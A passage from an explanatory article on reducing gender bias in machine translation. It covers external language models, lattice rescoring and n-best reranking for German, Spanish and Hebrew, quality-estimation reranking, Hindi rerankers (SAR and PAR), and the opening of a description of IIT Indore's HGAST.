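Both methods also scored about 2.5 BLEU points below the base model in this test, although neither had lost that much with matching labels. The references for this test differ from the originals only in the gender of words that refer to the speaker, and both methods got more of those words right than the base model did, so the loss must come from other words. Fucci and colleagues suspect that the gender-specific models also learned other differences in how men and women talk, such as word choice. A feminine model might then translate a man's talk in wording that is further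 from the reference, which is based on what a man said. If so, the loss may partly be a product of the simulation. Real recordings of speakers whose voices don't match their gender would show whether it is.

### What the method needs, and the loss of speed

Fucci and colleagues describe their method as working without labelled speech translation data. This is true of training, where it avoids the speaker labels that the specialised models need for roughly 250,000 segments per language, but the method still relies on two other kinds of label.

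Replacing the decoder's language model requires knowing the speaker's gender at translation time. A conference organiser can usually provide it, and an app user can choose a setting, but a service that translates unknown recordings may have no reliable source. In that case, the service can set both language-model weights to zero and use the unchanged base model, which is not an option with the specialised models.

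Tuning the weights also requires a benchmark. For each language, Fucci and colleagues used between 560 and 607 hand-annotated MuST-SHE sentences with speaker-dependent words. This set is small compared with the training data, but they note that no similar benchmark exists for other target languages. A developer working on Polish or Arabic would have to create one, or guess the weights and rely on small errors having little effect.

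The method also requires access to the model's probabilities at every step and to its encoder's output, so a developer who only receives finished translations from a commercial service can't use it. Somebody who knows the target language also has to write the search patterns for first-person sentences.

The clearest drawback of the inference-time method is its speed. The base model generated 165 tokens per second on one graphics processor, while the inference-time method generated 100, about 40% fewer. At each step, the system runs the decoder a second time to obtain the internal model's probabilities and then runs the external model. Fucci and colleagues ran these steps one after the other. They expect that running them in parallel and storing intermediate results would recover some of the lost speed, but they did not measure an optimised version. The specialised models run at normal speed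 because each is an ordinary translation model.

Before deployment, replacing the language model takes less computation than training specialised models, because the external models train only on text, and audio input is about eight times as long as the corresponding text. It also takes less storage. One base model and two external models have 162 million weights in total, while two specialised models have 232 million, or 348 million if the developer also keeps the base model for speakers of unknown gender.

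In principle, a third external model could handle non-binary forms. Fucci and colleagues mention this idea because current speech translation data contains no such forms. The external model would need only written text that uses them consistently, which seems easier to collect than a comparable corpus of translated speech. The base model would still have to assign the new endings enough probability for the external model to make a difference.

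### No replication on newer systems

FBK has published the code, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have independently replicated the comparison, or tested the method on other language families or on the large speech models that came later. The evidence comes from one research group, one relatively small base model per language and one benchmark of TED talks.

Newer systems would be a harder test, because *Different Speech Translation Models* found a stronger masculine default in them. An external language model doesn't depend on the voice, so it could supply the gender information that these systems lose. But if a system favors masculine forms 10 to 1, weights like those that worked in 2023 would not be enough. Higher weights would correct more endings but, judging by the 2023 results, would also reduce translation quality.

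## Searching and reranking a model's own alternative translations

Mixing in an external language model can change words in a translation that have nothing to do with gender. Saunders and Byrne avoided this in 2020 with lattice rescoring, in which a second model chooses among versions of a finished translation that differ only in their gendered words.

They had fine-tuned that second model on hand-written sentences about professions, so the method still involves training. In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) dropped the second model. They searched the original model's alternative translations and selected one with a simple grammatical check. In English–German, this raised WinoMT accuracy from 60.1% to 81.8%, while BLEU fell from 42.7 to 42.6.

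### From "der Arzt" to "die Ärztin"

In "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy", the doctor is a woman. If the original model makes her a man, lattice rescoring can correct the translation as follows:

1. The original model translates the sentence, with "der Arzt" for "the doctor".
2. A program looks up each German word in an inflection list. The list gives "die" as an alternative to "der", and "Ärztin" as an alternative to "Arzt".
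3. The program combines these forms into a lattice, a network in which each path is one version of the translation. For these two words, the paths are "der Arzt", "die Arzt", "der Ärztin" and "die Ärztin".
4. The fine-tuned model receives the English sentence, and beam search looks for the path to which this model gives the highest probability.

In symbols, with y₀ for the first translation and V(y₀) for all its gendered variants, the result is

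y* = argmax p_tuned(y | x), over all y in V(y₀)

Saunders and Byrne generated the inflection lists automatically, so the lattice contains mismatches like "die Arzt" and probably some forms that aren't words. They relied on the fine-tuned model to give these a low probability.

Catastrophic forgetting does little harm here, because the fine-tuned model only chooses between forms of words that the original model produced. The table shows results for three of the fine-tuned models.

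| Translations | German BLEU | German accuracy | Spanish BLEU | Spanish accuracy | Hebrew BLEU | Hebrew accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 60.1 | 27.8 | 49.6 | 23.8 | 51.3 |
| Rescored, no WinoMT professions in training | 42.7 | 68.3 | 27.8 | 62.4 | 23.9 | 56.2 |
| Rescored, training stopped early | 42.7 | 74.5 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 23.9 | 58.4 |
| Rescored, trained to convergence | 42.5 | 81.7 | 27.7 | 68.4 | 23.6 | 63.8 |

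When the converged model translated German on its own, it was 85.3% accurate but lost 6.2 BLEU points. When it was used as a rescorer for German, it lost 0.2 points. Rescoring kept more than four-fifths of the model's accuracy gain in German and Spanish, and just under three-fifths in Hebrew.

Rescoring needs only the text of the first translation, so it also works on systems whose weights are secret. Saunders and Byrne applied the converged models to the commercial translations that Stanovsky and colleagues collected in 2019. The table gives WinoMT accuracy before and after rescoring.

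| System | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 74.1 → 82.0 | 47.3 → 65.8 | 48.1 → 63.9 |
| Google | 59.4 → 80.0 | 53.1 → 68.9 | 53.7 → 64.6 |
| Amazon | 62.4 → 81.8 | 59.4 → 71.1 | 50.5 → 62.8 |
| SYSTRAN | 48.6 → 78.4 | 45.6 → 66.0 | 46.6 → 62.5 |

In German, the best and worst systems were 25.5 points apart before rescoring and 3.6 points apart afterwards. The final accuracy therefore seems to depend mostly on the inflection lists and the rescoring model, and much less on how biased the original system was.

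### What beam search leaves out

Reranking can correct a gender error only if the model's alternative translations include the right form. There is reason to expect that they do, because beam search discards many feminine forms to which the model gives a fair probability. In the German–English comparison by Roberts and colleagues, beam search replaced "she" and "her" with masculine pronouns more often than sampling did, and it never replaced a masculine pronoun with a feminine one.

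Roberts and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens. Sampling at a temperature of 1 follows the model's probabilities, while sampling at 0 always takes the most probable token, as greedy decoding does. Lowering the temperature shifted the pronouns toward whichever gender was more frequent in the training data, in translation from both French and German.

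A wider beam doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Saunders and colleagues kept 20 partial translations at each step instead of 4, and still returned the most probable result, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 59.0% in German, from 47.8% to 46.4% in Spanish and from 47.5% to 46.8% in Hebrew. But a wider beam does produce a longer n-best list, the ranked list of complete translations that the search has found, and the correct form may be further down that list.

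### A second search with the same model

Ordinary n-best lists can contain little variety in gender. Saunders and colleagues printed the lists for five randomly chosen WinoMT sentences, including "The broker called the client because she had new stocks to recommend". All four German candidates translated "the broker" as "der Makler", a male broker. They differed in the word for the client and, in one case, in the pronoun. In the other lists, the candidates differed mainly in synonyms and verb forms.

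To get more variety, Saunders and colleagues ran a second, constrained search. They took the most probable translation from an ordinary beam search of width 4 and expanded it into a lattice of gendered variants, as in the 2020 method. The same model then searched only the paths in this lattice. For the broker sentence, the new list of four included "Die Maklerin rief den Kunden an, weil sie neue Aktien zu empfehlen hatte", in which the broker is female. The model had given this version too low a probability for it to appear in the ordinary list.

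The constrained search roughly doubles the decoding work because the model processes the sentence twice. Saunders and colleagues point out that a better implementation could reuse the encoder's output or apply some constraints in the first search. Neither shortcut would be possible with a separate rescoring model.

### How the reranker chooses

Having "die Maklerin" in the list isn't enough, since the model still prefers "der Makler". The reranking algorithm therefore puts gender ahead of probability:

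1. Find a gendered pronoun in the English sentence and record its gender. Here it is "she", which is feminine.
2. Find the person to whom the pronoun refers, here the broker.
3. Give every candidate translation a score of 0.
4. In each candidate, use a word alignment to find the words that translate the person.
5. Determine the grammatical gender of each of these words, and add 1 to the candidate's score for each word that matches the pronoun.
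6. Keep the candidates with the highest score. If there are several, return the one that the translation model considers most probable.

If the alignment links "the broker" to both the German article and the noun, "die Maklerin" scores 2 and "der Makler" scores 0. A mismatch such as "der Maklerin" scores only 1, so counting the words separately also favours candidates whose article and noun agree. If no candidate contains a matching word, all score 0 and the reranker returns the model's first choice.

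Since the reranker uses probability only to break ties, it can select a translation that the model scores as much less likely. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a news sentence about a politician, "Calderon, who had led polls before election day". The German word for "who" is "der" for a man and "die" for a woman. The masculine version had a log probability of −12.3 and the feminine one −14.6, which makes the masculine about ten times as likely. The reranker still selects "die" if it has the information that Calderon is a woman, whereas an external language model with the weights in the earlier "nueva" example could only overcome a ratio of about three to one.

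When the label is wrong, the same rule will choose an improbable translation that matches the label over a probable and correct one. The result therefore depends heavily on the first two steps, and Saunders and colleagues tested two ways of carrying them out.

With given gender, called the oracle condition, the program receives the person and the gender as input. In the paper's tests, these came from WinoMT's labels. In practice, a user could supply them, or a service could run the reranker once for each gender and show both results. With inferred gender, the program works out the person and the gender from the English sentence using a coreference model, which determines the noun a pronoun refers to. The coreference model in the tests was a version of RoBERTa, a language model for analysing text.

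### Results in German, Spanish and Hebrew

Testing with inferred gender is more realistic for a text translator, while testing with given gender shows how much perfect gender information would help. The general test sets used for BLEU have no gender labels, so there are no BLEU scores for given gender.

| Beam | Method | German BLEU | German accuracy | Spanish BLEU | Spanish accuracy | Hebrew BLEU | Hebrew accuracy |
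|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ordinary search | 42.7 | 60.1 | 27.5 | 47.8 | 23.8 | 47.5 |
| 4 | Constrained search only | 42.7 | 59.1 | 27.8 | 48.3 | 23.8 | 47.4 |
| 4 | Reranking only, inferred | 42.7 | 65.9 | 27.5 | 52.6 | 23.8 | 51.3 |
| 4 | Constrained search and reranking, inferred | 42.7 | 76.4 | 27.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 | 53.6 |
| 4 | Constrained search and reranking, given | – | 77.9 | – | 55.7 | – | 54.5 |
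| 20 | Ordinary search | 42.3 | 59.0 | 27.3 | 46.4 | 24.0 | 46.8 |
| 20 | Constrained search only | 42.7 | 59.0 | 27.8 | 48.3 | 23.8 | 47.3 |
| 20 | Reranking only, inferred | 42.2 | 72.9 | 27.3 | 60.2 | 24.0 | 57.8 |
| 20 | Constrained search and reranking, inferred | 42.6 | 81.8 | 27.8 | 63.5 | 23.8 | 62.8 |
| 20 | Constrained search and reranking, given | – | 84.2 | – | 66.3 | – | 65.3 |

The constrained search has almost no effect on its own, because the most probable variant is usually still the original translation. Reranking ordinary lists achieves a little over a third of the full method's improvement in German with a beam of 4. With a beam of 20, it achieves about three-fifths in German, two-thirds in Hebrew and four-fifths in Spanish. A long ordinary list evidently contains many of the right forms already, and the constraints add most when the list is short or the model rarely varies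 gender.

Spanish and Hebrew benefit more from the wider beam than German does. With a beam of 4, the full method adds only about 6 points in each, compared with more than 15 at a beam of 20. Saunders and colleagues also tested widths in between, with the gender given. The largest improvement came between 4 and 8, and widths beyond 12 added little, so a developer could get most of the benefit with less computation.

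In German, the remaining errors were fairly even between men and women, as ΔG went from 18.6 to −2.6. In Spanish, ΔG fell from 38.4 to 10.9, so the system still did better on men.

With constrained search and reranking combined, accuracy was at most 2.8 points lower when a coreference model inferred the gender than when the gender was given. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the sentences that confuse the coreference model are also hard for the translation model, which would get them wrong anyway. But their coreference model was trained on Winograd problems, short puzzles about which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. WinoMT consists of very similar sentences, so the loss could be greater on ordinary text.

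BLEU hardly changed in any language. This is good evidence that the method leaves the general wording intact, but we can't infer much from it about whether the reranker chose the right genders in those news sentences and talks.

### Reranking on top of fine-tuning

Saunders and colleagues also reran the 2020 method and then added their reranker to it. These are the accuracies with a beam of 20 and inferred gender.

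| Method | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, constrained search and reranking | 81.8 | 63.5 | 62.8 |
| Rescoring with a fine-tuned model | 79.6 | 62.1 | 52.8 |
| Rescoring with a fine-tuned model, then reranking | 83.6 | 73.9 | 62.9 |

Combining the fine-tuned model with reranking gave the highest accuracy in German and Spanish, and matched the original model with reranking in Hebrew. Accuracy improved most in Spanish, probably because the fine-tuned model puts more feminine forms in the list the reranker chooses from.

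The table also shows the original model with reranking ahead of the fine-tuned rescorer in all three languages. This lead is less certain because the rerun of the 2020 method scored below its published results, which were 81.7% in German, 68.4% in Spanish and 63.8% in Hebrew. Saunders and colleagues attribute the difference to training settings or changes in WinoMT. Compared with the published figures, the original model with reranking is level in German, about 5 points behind in Spanish and 1 point behind in Hebrew.

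### Tools in place of labelled data

The method needs no gender-labelled translations and no training of the translation model. Instead, it depends on several language tools:

| Task | Tool |
|---|---|
| Listing the gendered forms of each word | DEMorphy for German, spaCy for Spanish, a small set of suffix rules for Hebrew |
| Finding the person to whom an English pronoun refers | RoBERTa, tuned for coreference |
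| Finding the words that translate that person | fast_align, a word aligner |
| Determining the gender of those words | The same morphological tools as for the inflection lists |

The method doesn't need the coreference model when the gender is already given, or the inflection lists when it reranks ordinary lists of translations. It always needs the aligner and the morphological analysis. All the experiments ran in parallel on ordinary processors in under an hour, except for training the original translation models and rerunning the 2020 method.

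The translation model needs no labelled data, but RoBERTa was trained on coreference problems that people had labelled. Such data exists for English, and one English coreference model works for every target language. A developer translating from a language without such a model would have to build one or ask users for the gender.

Each tool also adds its own errors. One of the five published examples is "The teacher explained the situation to the chief and felt understood by her". All four ordinary German candidates made the chief a man, so reranking could not correct the gender. It still replaced the first candidate, which had "dem Chef", with one that had "dem Obersten", a less suitable word that is also masculine. Saunders and colleagues attribute the change to a poor alignment.

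Keeping the tools separate lets a developer extend them without changing the translation model. To test this for non-binary forms, Saunders and colleagues took 1,826 WinoMT sentences with "they" or "them". They added one German translation with placeholders for new endings to each list of 20 masculine candidates. After they added the placeholder patterns to the gender check, the reranker found the right translation in 92% of cases. The test measured only selection, because the translation model hadn't produced the new forms.

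### When the right form isn't there

Rescoring and reranking can't choose a translation that is missing from the list. In the example of the teacher and the chief, even the constrained search kept the chief masculine in all four of its translations, varying the gender of only the teacher and the pronoun. A wider beam gives the search room to vary the gender of both people.

Some correct translations are missing however wide the beam is, because a lattice contains only forms of the words in the first translation. If a weak model translates "carpenter" with an unrelated word, changing that word's gender won't produce the word for "carpenter". Saunders and Byrne say this is why rescoring kept so little of the fine-tuned model's improvement in Hebrew, where their original model was trained on only 185,000 sentence pairs.

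Their results for commercial systems suggest that the short list of Hebrew suffix rules may also have failed to produce some of the feminine forms. Rescoring brought the commercial Hebrew translations to between 62.5% and 64.6%, about the same as the 63.8% for their own weak model. Yet the fine-tuned rescorer had reached 72.6% when it translated freely. If the quality of the first translation were the only obstacle, at least one of the commercial systems should have come closer to 72.6%.

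For some words, a program cannot produce the form for the other gender by changing an ending. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from July 2026, when ChatGPT translated a sentence about a male housekeeper into Italian using the feminine "la governante". Changing only the article gives "il governante", which means a ruler.

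Using random sampling instead of search doesn't always produce the missing form either. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* sampled 128 translations of a sentence about a female mechanic from each of several OPUS-MT models, a family of free translation systems. The mechanic was a woman in 43 of the 128 Spanish translations, so a list of 20 samples would almost certainly include a correct one, but she was not a woman in any of the Russian translations.

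Russian also shows why checking only the noun may not be enough. Some feminine names for professions sound disrespectful, so Russian speakers often refer to a woman using the masculine noun with a feminine verb. The OPUS-MT model sometimes did the same. A reranker that checks only the noun would treat such a translation as masculine and could pass it over even though it is acceptable.

### Reranking by overall quality

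Reranking has become a common way to improve translations in general, usually with a quality estimation model, which scores a translation without a human reference. Unlike the gender check of 2021, such a model scores the whole sentence, and its preferences can bring bias back in. (For Hindi, *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) combines quality and gender in one reranking score.)

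*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested this on English sentences that leave a person's gender open. TowerInstruct produced 50 candidate translations per sentence in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Russian, and one of two versions of COMETKiwi then picked the candidate it scored highest. The last column shows feminine matches minus masculine matches with the gendered words in human reference translations, so zero means an even balance.

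| Selection | Quality against feminine references (COMET) | Quality against masculine references (COMET) | Feminine minus masculine matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 86.7 | 88.5 | −45.7 |
| COMETKiwi 22 | 87.7 | 89.4 | −46.8 |
| COMETKiwi 23 XXL | 87.5 | 89.1 | −43.5 |

Both scorers improved translation quality but barely changed the masculine surplus, which the older one slightly increased and the newer one slightly reduced.

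A quality score is more useful when the sentence states the gender. Zaranis and colleagues tested the scorers in eight target languages, using pairs of human translations that differed only in gender. COMETKiwi 23 XXL scored the wrong version higher in 7% of cases and was about equally reliable for men and women. COMETKiwi 22 was wrong in 11% and made 1.7 times as many errors on women as on men. The newer scorer might therefore replace the aligner and the morphological analysis for such sentences. But when only the preceding sentence revealed the gender, its error rate doubled to 14%, and it made more than twice as many errors on women as on men.

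Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, try to correct the scores themselves. A language model first writes feminine, masculine and neutral versions of a translation, and an ordinary quality model scores each version. If the English doesn't indicate gender, the scores should be equal, so the gap between the highest and the lowest serves as a measure of bias. The final score is

q = w × q_LLM + (1 − w) × q_original, with w = B / (1 + B)

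Here q_original is the ordinary score, and q_LLM is the score from a language model instructed to look for gender bias. B is five times the gap between the scores of two versions of an ambiguous sentence, plus five times a similar measure for sentences that state the gender. If the two versions score 0.85 and 0.80, B is 0.25 and q_LLM has a weight of 20%.

This raised the average score of feminine translations, as a fraction of the masculine score, from 0.983 to 0.995 in Spanish, from 0.979 to 0.992 in Italian and from 0.978 to 0.986 in French. The differences are small, but even a small one can change which candidate a reranker picks. Jang and colleagues tested FairQE on finished translations, so these figures don't show how much it would change a system's output. Running it on 50 candidates per sentence would also take many calls to a language model.

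### What stronger models leave to correct

Translation models have improved since 2021, so reranking now has fewer errors to correct in sentences that state the gender. In November 2026, Manna and colleagues reported that TowerPlus, an open language model trained for translation, reached a minimal pair accuracy of 64.3% in Italian, 70.5% in French, 79.9% in German and 87.0% in Spanish without reranking. This measure requires both the "he" and the "she" version of a sentence to be right, so ordinary accuracy on the same sentences can't be lower. In Spanish, TowerPlus is therefore well ahead of the 73.9% that Saunders and colleagues reached with fine-tuning and reranking together.

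The masculine default remains despite this progress. When the English used "they", 89% to 93% of TowerPlus's gendered translations were masculine, depending on the language. Manna and colleagues also switched off up to 20 attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between words, choosing those that responded most to the pronoun. This disrupted feminine forms but left masculine ones largely unaffected. Feminine translations therefore seem to require information from the pronoun that masculine ones do not.

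When a sentence is ambiguous, it gives no gender for the translation to agree with, so reranking for agreement can't help and the remaining option is to offer several translations. In *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024), Garg, Gheini and colleagues at Apple used lattice rescoring to prepare training data for this purpose. They fine-tuned a model to follow masculine and feminine tags in the English, then used it to search a lattice of gendered variants of each human translation for an all-masculine and an all-feminine version. Because the lattice permits no other changes, the two versions differ only in gender.

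A new translation model trained on this data writes both forms wherever the gender is ambiguous and marks which person each pair refers to. For "The secretary was angry with the boss", a user can choose the gender of the secretary and the boss separately. In translation into six European languages, 81% to 94% of the sentences for which the model offered alternatives were ambiguous, and it offered them for 77% to 94% of the ambiguous sentences. BLEU on a general test was unchanged for German and Spanish and fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points for French, Portuguese, Russian and Italian. The search takes place entirely before training, so the finished model needs no second pass, aligner or inflection list when it translates.

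## Correcting translations into Hindi without retraining

In translation into German or Spanish, a reranker mostly has to replace masculine forms with feminine ones. Translations into Hindi, though correct Hindi, often no longer show whether the person is a man or a woman. *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation*, by a team at BITS Pilani, an Indian university, tests two ways of keeping gender visible without changing any model's weights.

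Two methods can correct Hindi translations without retraining the model. One favors sentence structures that show gender, and the other can add a word for "man" or "woman". According to Hindi-speaking annotators, adding these words raised the share of translations that preserved the gender from 10.3% to 81.3%, but lowered average fluency from 4.36 to 3.37 out of 5. Changing the sentence structure raised the share by only 8.3 percentage points, with almost no loss of fluency.

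### How a correct sentence hides gender

Hindi uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so readers often learn a person's gender from the verb. In "She recently became an engineer", the Hindi for "became" is "bani", while for a man it would be "bana". But when a sentence describes a completed action with an object, the subject usually takes the marker "ne" and the verb agrees with the object instead, a pattern linguists call ergative.

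"She completed the project" can therefore become "Usne project pura kiya". "Usne" is "he" or "she" with the marker attached, and "pura kiya" ("completed") is masculine because "project" is a masculine noun in Hindi. "He completed the project" has the same translation. A feminine verb wouldn't show that the subject is a woman either. In one of the paper's translations, a male clerk completed the project, but the verb is the feminine "puri ki" because it agrees with "pariyojana", a feminine word for "project".

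Two other features of Hindi have a similar effect. The respectful pronoun "unhonne", which also contains the marker "ne", can mean "he", "she" or "they". The verb "hai" ("is") has no gender, so the Hindi for "She is a skilled babysitter" can also describe a man.

The BITS Pilani researchers count such translations as failures because the English states the gender and a Hindi reader can't tell what it is. This standard is demanding, since the sentences are ordinary Hindi that a human translator might well write, especially if the rest of the text makes the gender clear. The gender is lost as often for men as for women, but a reader who assumes that engineers are men will get it wrong only when the engineer is a woman.

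### Sentences that state a gender

The researchers built a benchmark of 37,345 English examples from 45 professions, 30 Indian names and 50 pairs of professions with contrasting stereotypes. They tested their remedies mainly on the 15,750 examples that state a gender, half of them about men and half about women. These are of three types:

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit gender | 7,500 | She started working as a social worker in 2020. |
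| Late binding | 2,250 | The engineer completed the project. Later, she received an award. |
| Two people | 6,000 | The engineer met with the nurse because he needed advice. |

A classifier program labels each Hindi translation as preserving, losing or reversing the gender. It looks for words like "woman", gendered names, and verb and adjective endings, and it checks for "ne" and honorific forms. A language model classifies the cases that these rules leave open. Two people labelled 100 examples, and the classifier's labels matched theirs 83.8% of the time overall and 93.9% of the time when it had found no gender.

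Five unmodified systems scored between 48% and 59% on the whole benchmark, and 63% to 76% of their translations contained "ne". The systems rarely preserved a stated gender, which the overall scores don't show. Sarvam, an Indian company's translation system, scored 58.43% overall but 15.99% on the examples that state a gender. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the figures were 57.18% and 11.07%. Both systems must therefore have scored about 90% on the remaining examples. Many of those give no gender, so a translation that shows none is correct.

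### Avoiding the construction or adding a word

Both remedies have GPT-4o-mini write five Hindi candidates and then select one, much as Saunders and colleagues selected from n-best lists. When the original translation comes from Sarvam, it joins the candidates. The Sarvam results therefore measure how well GPT-4o-mini can repair another system's translations, not whether Sarvam's own alternatives contain better forms.

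The Source-Aware Reranker (SAR) tries to avoid constructions that hide gender. It selects the candidate y with the highest score for the English sentence x:

S(y) = 0.35 × Q(y) + 1.0 × G(x, y) − 0.35 × E(y)

Q is a rough estimate of quality based on the translation's length, repeated words and the amount of Latin script. G rewards candidates that, according to the classifier, preserve the gender, and E penalises ergative and honorific constructions. If all three scores run from 0 to 1, a candidate that fully preserves the gender always beats one that doesn't, because the other two terms can change the difference by at most 0.7.

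For the social worker, the unmodified translation uses "usne … kaam karna shuru kiya" ("started working"), which doesn't show gender. SAR selected a candidate with "vah … karyarat hui" ("became employed"), where the feminine "hui" shows the gender without an extra word for "woman".

The Phenomenon-Aware Reranker (PAR) can leave the construction alone and add "mahila" ("woman") or "purush" ("man"). It works in three steps:

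1. A program identifies which of the three types the English belongs to.
2. GPT-4o-mini writes five candidates from a prompt for that type. For explicit-gender sentences, the prompt names the person's gender and asks the model to keep it recoverable. For sentences with two people, it asks the model to work out whom the pronoun refers to before translating.
3. The program selects a candidate by looking for words from lists of masculine and feminine Hindi terms, with a stricter threshold for examples with several clauses.

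In the babysitter sentence, PAR changed "ek kushal babysitter" ("a skilled babysitter") to "ek kushal mahila babysitter" ("a skilled woman babysitter"). PAR combines prompting with reranking, since its prompts change both the candidate translations and which one is chosen.

Neither method needs gender-labelled translations for training, or access to a translation model's probabilities. A developer could therefore use them with a commercial service, unlike the external language models of Fucci and colleagues. Someone still has to write the Hindi word lists and grammatical rules, and every sentence requires several candidates from GPT-4o-mini.

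### Automatic results

The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent. "Stated gender" covers all 15,750 examples that state a gender, and the last column gives the share of their translations that contain "ne".

| System | Explicit gender | Late binding | Two people | Stated gender | With "ne" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | 26.7 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 15.99 | 84.5 |
| Sarvam, prompt only | 26.0 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 14.63 | 83.3 |
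| Sarvam with SAR | 61.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 32.47 | 75.5 |
| Sarvam with PAR | 59.6 | 27.2 | 45.7 | 49.66 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.1 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 11.07 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini with SAR | 59.4 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 30.17 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini with PAR | 64.4 | 49.5 | 44.0 | 54.47 | 84.0 |

SAR improved almost only the explicit-gender sentences, where it did about as well as PAR, and slightly better with Sarvam. It barely helped when the gender came from a later sentence or from a pronoun that could refer to either of two people, probably because the five candidates rarely showed the gender. Three-quarters of the translations still contained "ne".

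Most of SAR's gain came from G, the reward for preserving gender. Selecting GPT-4o-mini's candidates by quality alone gave 11.39%, practically the same as no reranking. Selecting by gender alone gave 29.24%, and the complete formula added less than a percentage point.

PAR helped with all three types while using "ne" nearly as often as before, because the words it adds show the gender whatever the verb agrees with. It rarely made Sarvam's translations worse, correcting 5,356 errors and introducing 53.

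Simply telling Sarvam to preserve gender did not work. The strongest prompt raised its score on the whole benchmark from 58.43% to 60.42%, but lowered its score on examples with a stated gender from 15.99% to 14.63%. The overall improvement must have come from the other examples, where accuracy rose from about 89% to 94%. This is evidence against using a single general instruction, but not against prompting in general, since PAR also relies on prompts.

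### What Hindi speakers thought of the translations

Two annotators fluent in Hindi compared PAR's translations with the unmodified ones for 150 examples, 50 of each type. They saw the English and both Hindi versions in random order, without knowing which Hindi version was PAR's. For each version, they judged whether it preserved the gender and rated its fluency from 1 to 5, where 3 means acceptable but noticeably unnatural and 4 means mostly natural.

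| Type | Gender preserved, original | Gender preserved, PAR | Fluency, original | Fluency, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit gender | 15.0% | 80.0% | 4.15 | 4.06 |
| Late binding | 6.0% | 77.0% | 4.57 | 2.67 |
| Two people | 10.0% | 87.0% | 4.35 | 3.37 |
| All | 10.3% | 81.3% | 4.36 | 3.37 |

Both overall changes are far larger than chance would explain. PAR's 95% confidence intervals are 76.7% to 85.7% for preservation rate and 3.22 to 3.50 for fluency.

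The annotators had no clear favourite, preferring the original translation in 42.3% of judgments and PAR in 39.3%, and calling the rest ties. Ordinary readers might like PAR less, because they would not see the English source or be asked about gender.

In a separate evaluation of 150 examples using the same procedure, SAR improved gender preservation by 8.3 points with essentially no loss of fluency. The researchers recommend SAR when the priority is readability and PAR when it is preserving a stated gender.

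### Why late-binding sentences suffer most

Late-binding examples account for nearly two-thirds of PAR's total loss of fluency because it is hard to find a place for the added word. In "She is a skilled babysitter", the profession is in the same clause as "she", and the Hindi for "woman babysitter" is an ordinary phrase. In "The clerk completed the project. Later, he received an award", the second sentence refers to the clerk only by a pronoun.

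The unmodified Hindi has "use ek puraskar mila", literally "to him or her an award came", which is natural but hides the gender. PAR produced "vah purush ne puraskar prapt kiya", roughly "that man received the award". A Hindi speaker would not normally refer back to the clerk like this. The pronoun is also in the wrong form, since "vah" should become "us" before a noun marked with "ne". Adding "purush" to "clerk" in the first sentence might sound better, although it would reveal the gender earlier than the English does.

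When the English sentence states the person's gender, the added word is usually harmless but sometimes unnecessary. For "She recently became an engineer", the original translation already had the feminine verb "bani", but PAR still changed "engineer" to "woman engineer". This draws attention to the engineer's gender, which the English does not do.

Since PAR already identifies the sentence type, a developer could limit the added words to explicit-gender sentences. In those sentences, preservation rose from 15% to 80% while fluency fell by only 0.09 points, a much better tradeoff than PAR's overall average.

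Another experiment suggests that late-binding sentences may not need the extra word. The researchers switched the added words and the type-specific prompts on and off separately, using GPT-4o-mini's candidates and the automatic classifier:

| Switched on | Explicit gender | Late binding | Two people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 20.8 |
| Added words only | 57.0 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 30.1 |
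| Type-specific prompts only | 23.7 | 100.0 | 18.5 | 32.6 |
| Both | 64.3 | 49.5 | 44.0 | 54.5 |

The prompts alone gave 100% accuracy on late-binding examples, and allowing added words halved it. Using the prompts alone for those examples and full PAR for the rest would bring the overall score to about 62%. But the annotators did not rate the prompt-only translations, and the classifier that scored them makes mistakes, so human readers would need to check the translations before anyone relies on the 100% score.

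### A classifier that looks for the added words

The main weakness of the automatic results is that the rerankers and the classifier use some of the same clues. PAR adds "mahila" or "purush", and the classifier counts these words as evidence of gender. The classifier's published procedure has no step to determine which person the word describes. If a translation attached "mahila" to the nurse, the classifier could score it as correct for a female engineer.

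SAR overlaps with the classifier even more directly, because SAR's gender score comes from the classifier. When the classifier wrongly labels a candidate as preserving the gender, SAR is likely to select that candidate and be scored as correct.

The human evaluation helps show whether this overlap inflated the results. The annotators rated equal numbers of each of the three types, so their results should be compared with the classifier's results averaged equally over the types. PAR's average gain by the classifier is 31 points with Sarvam and 43 with GPT-4o-mini, while the annotators found a gain of 71, so the overlap evidently did not inflate PAR's results, at least on this sample. SAR's gain is 12 to 14 points by the classifier and 8.3 by the annotators, assuming that its sample had the same mix of types. This difference may be a sign of inflation, but with 150 examples it could also be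 chance.

The annotators therefore confirm that PAR preserves gender far more often than SAR, but the exact percentages in the automatic results are unreliable. The examples are also artificial and short. In a longer passage, a name or another verb might already reveal the person's gender, so the added words would be less useful.

### HGAST, a correction layer for speech

In late September 2026, the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Indore announced Hierarchical Gender Arbitration for Speech Translation (HGAST), which corrects speech translations from English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati that use masculine verb forms for a woman. *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (Free Press Journal, 2026) gives the example of "I went", for which a Hindi-speaking man says "gaya" and a woman "gayi".

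HGAST works on the output of an existing translation system, which needs no retraining, as Mid-Day's *World Translation Day 2026* (2026) also reports. Free Press Journal describes four steps:

1. HGAST detects the speaker's gender from the voice.
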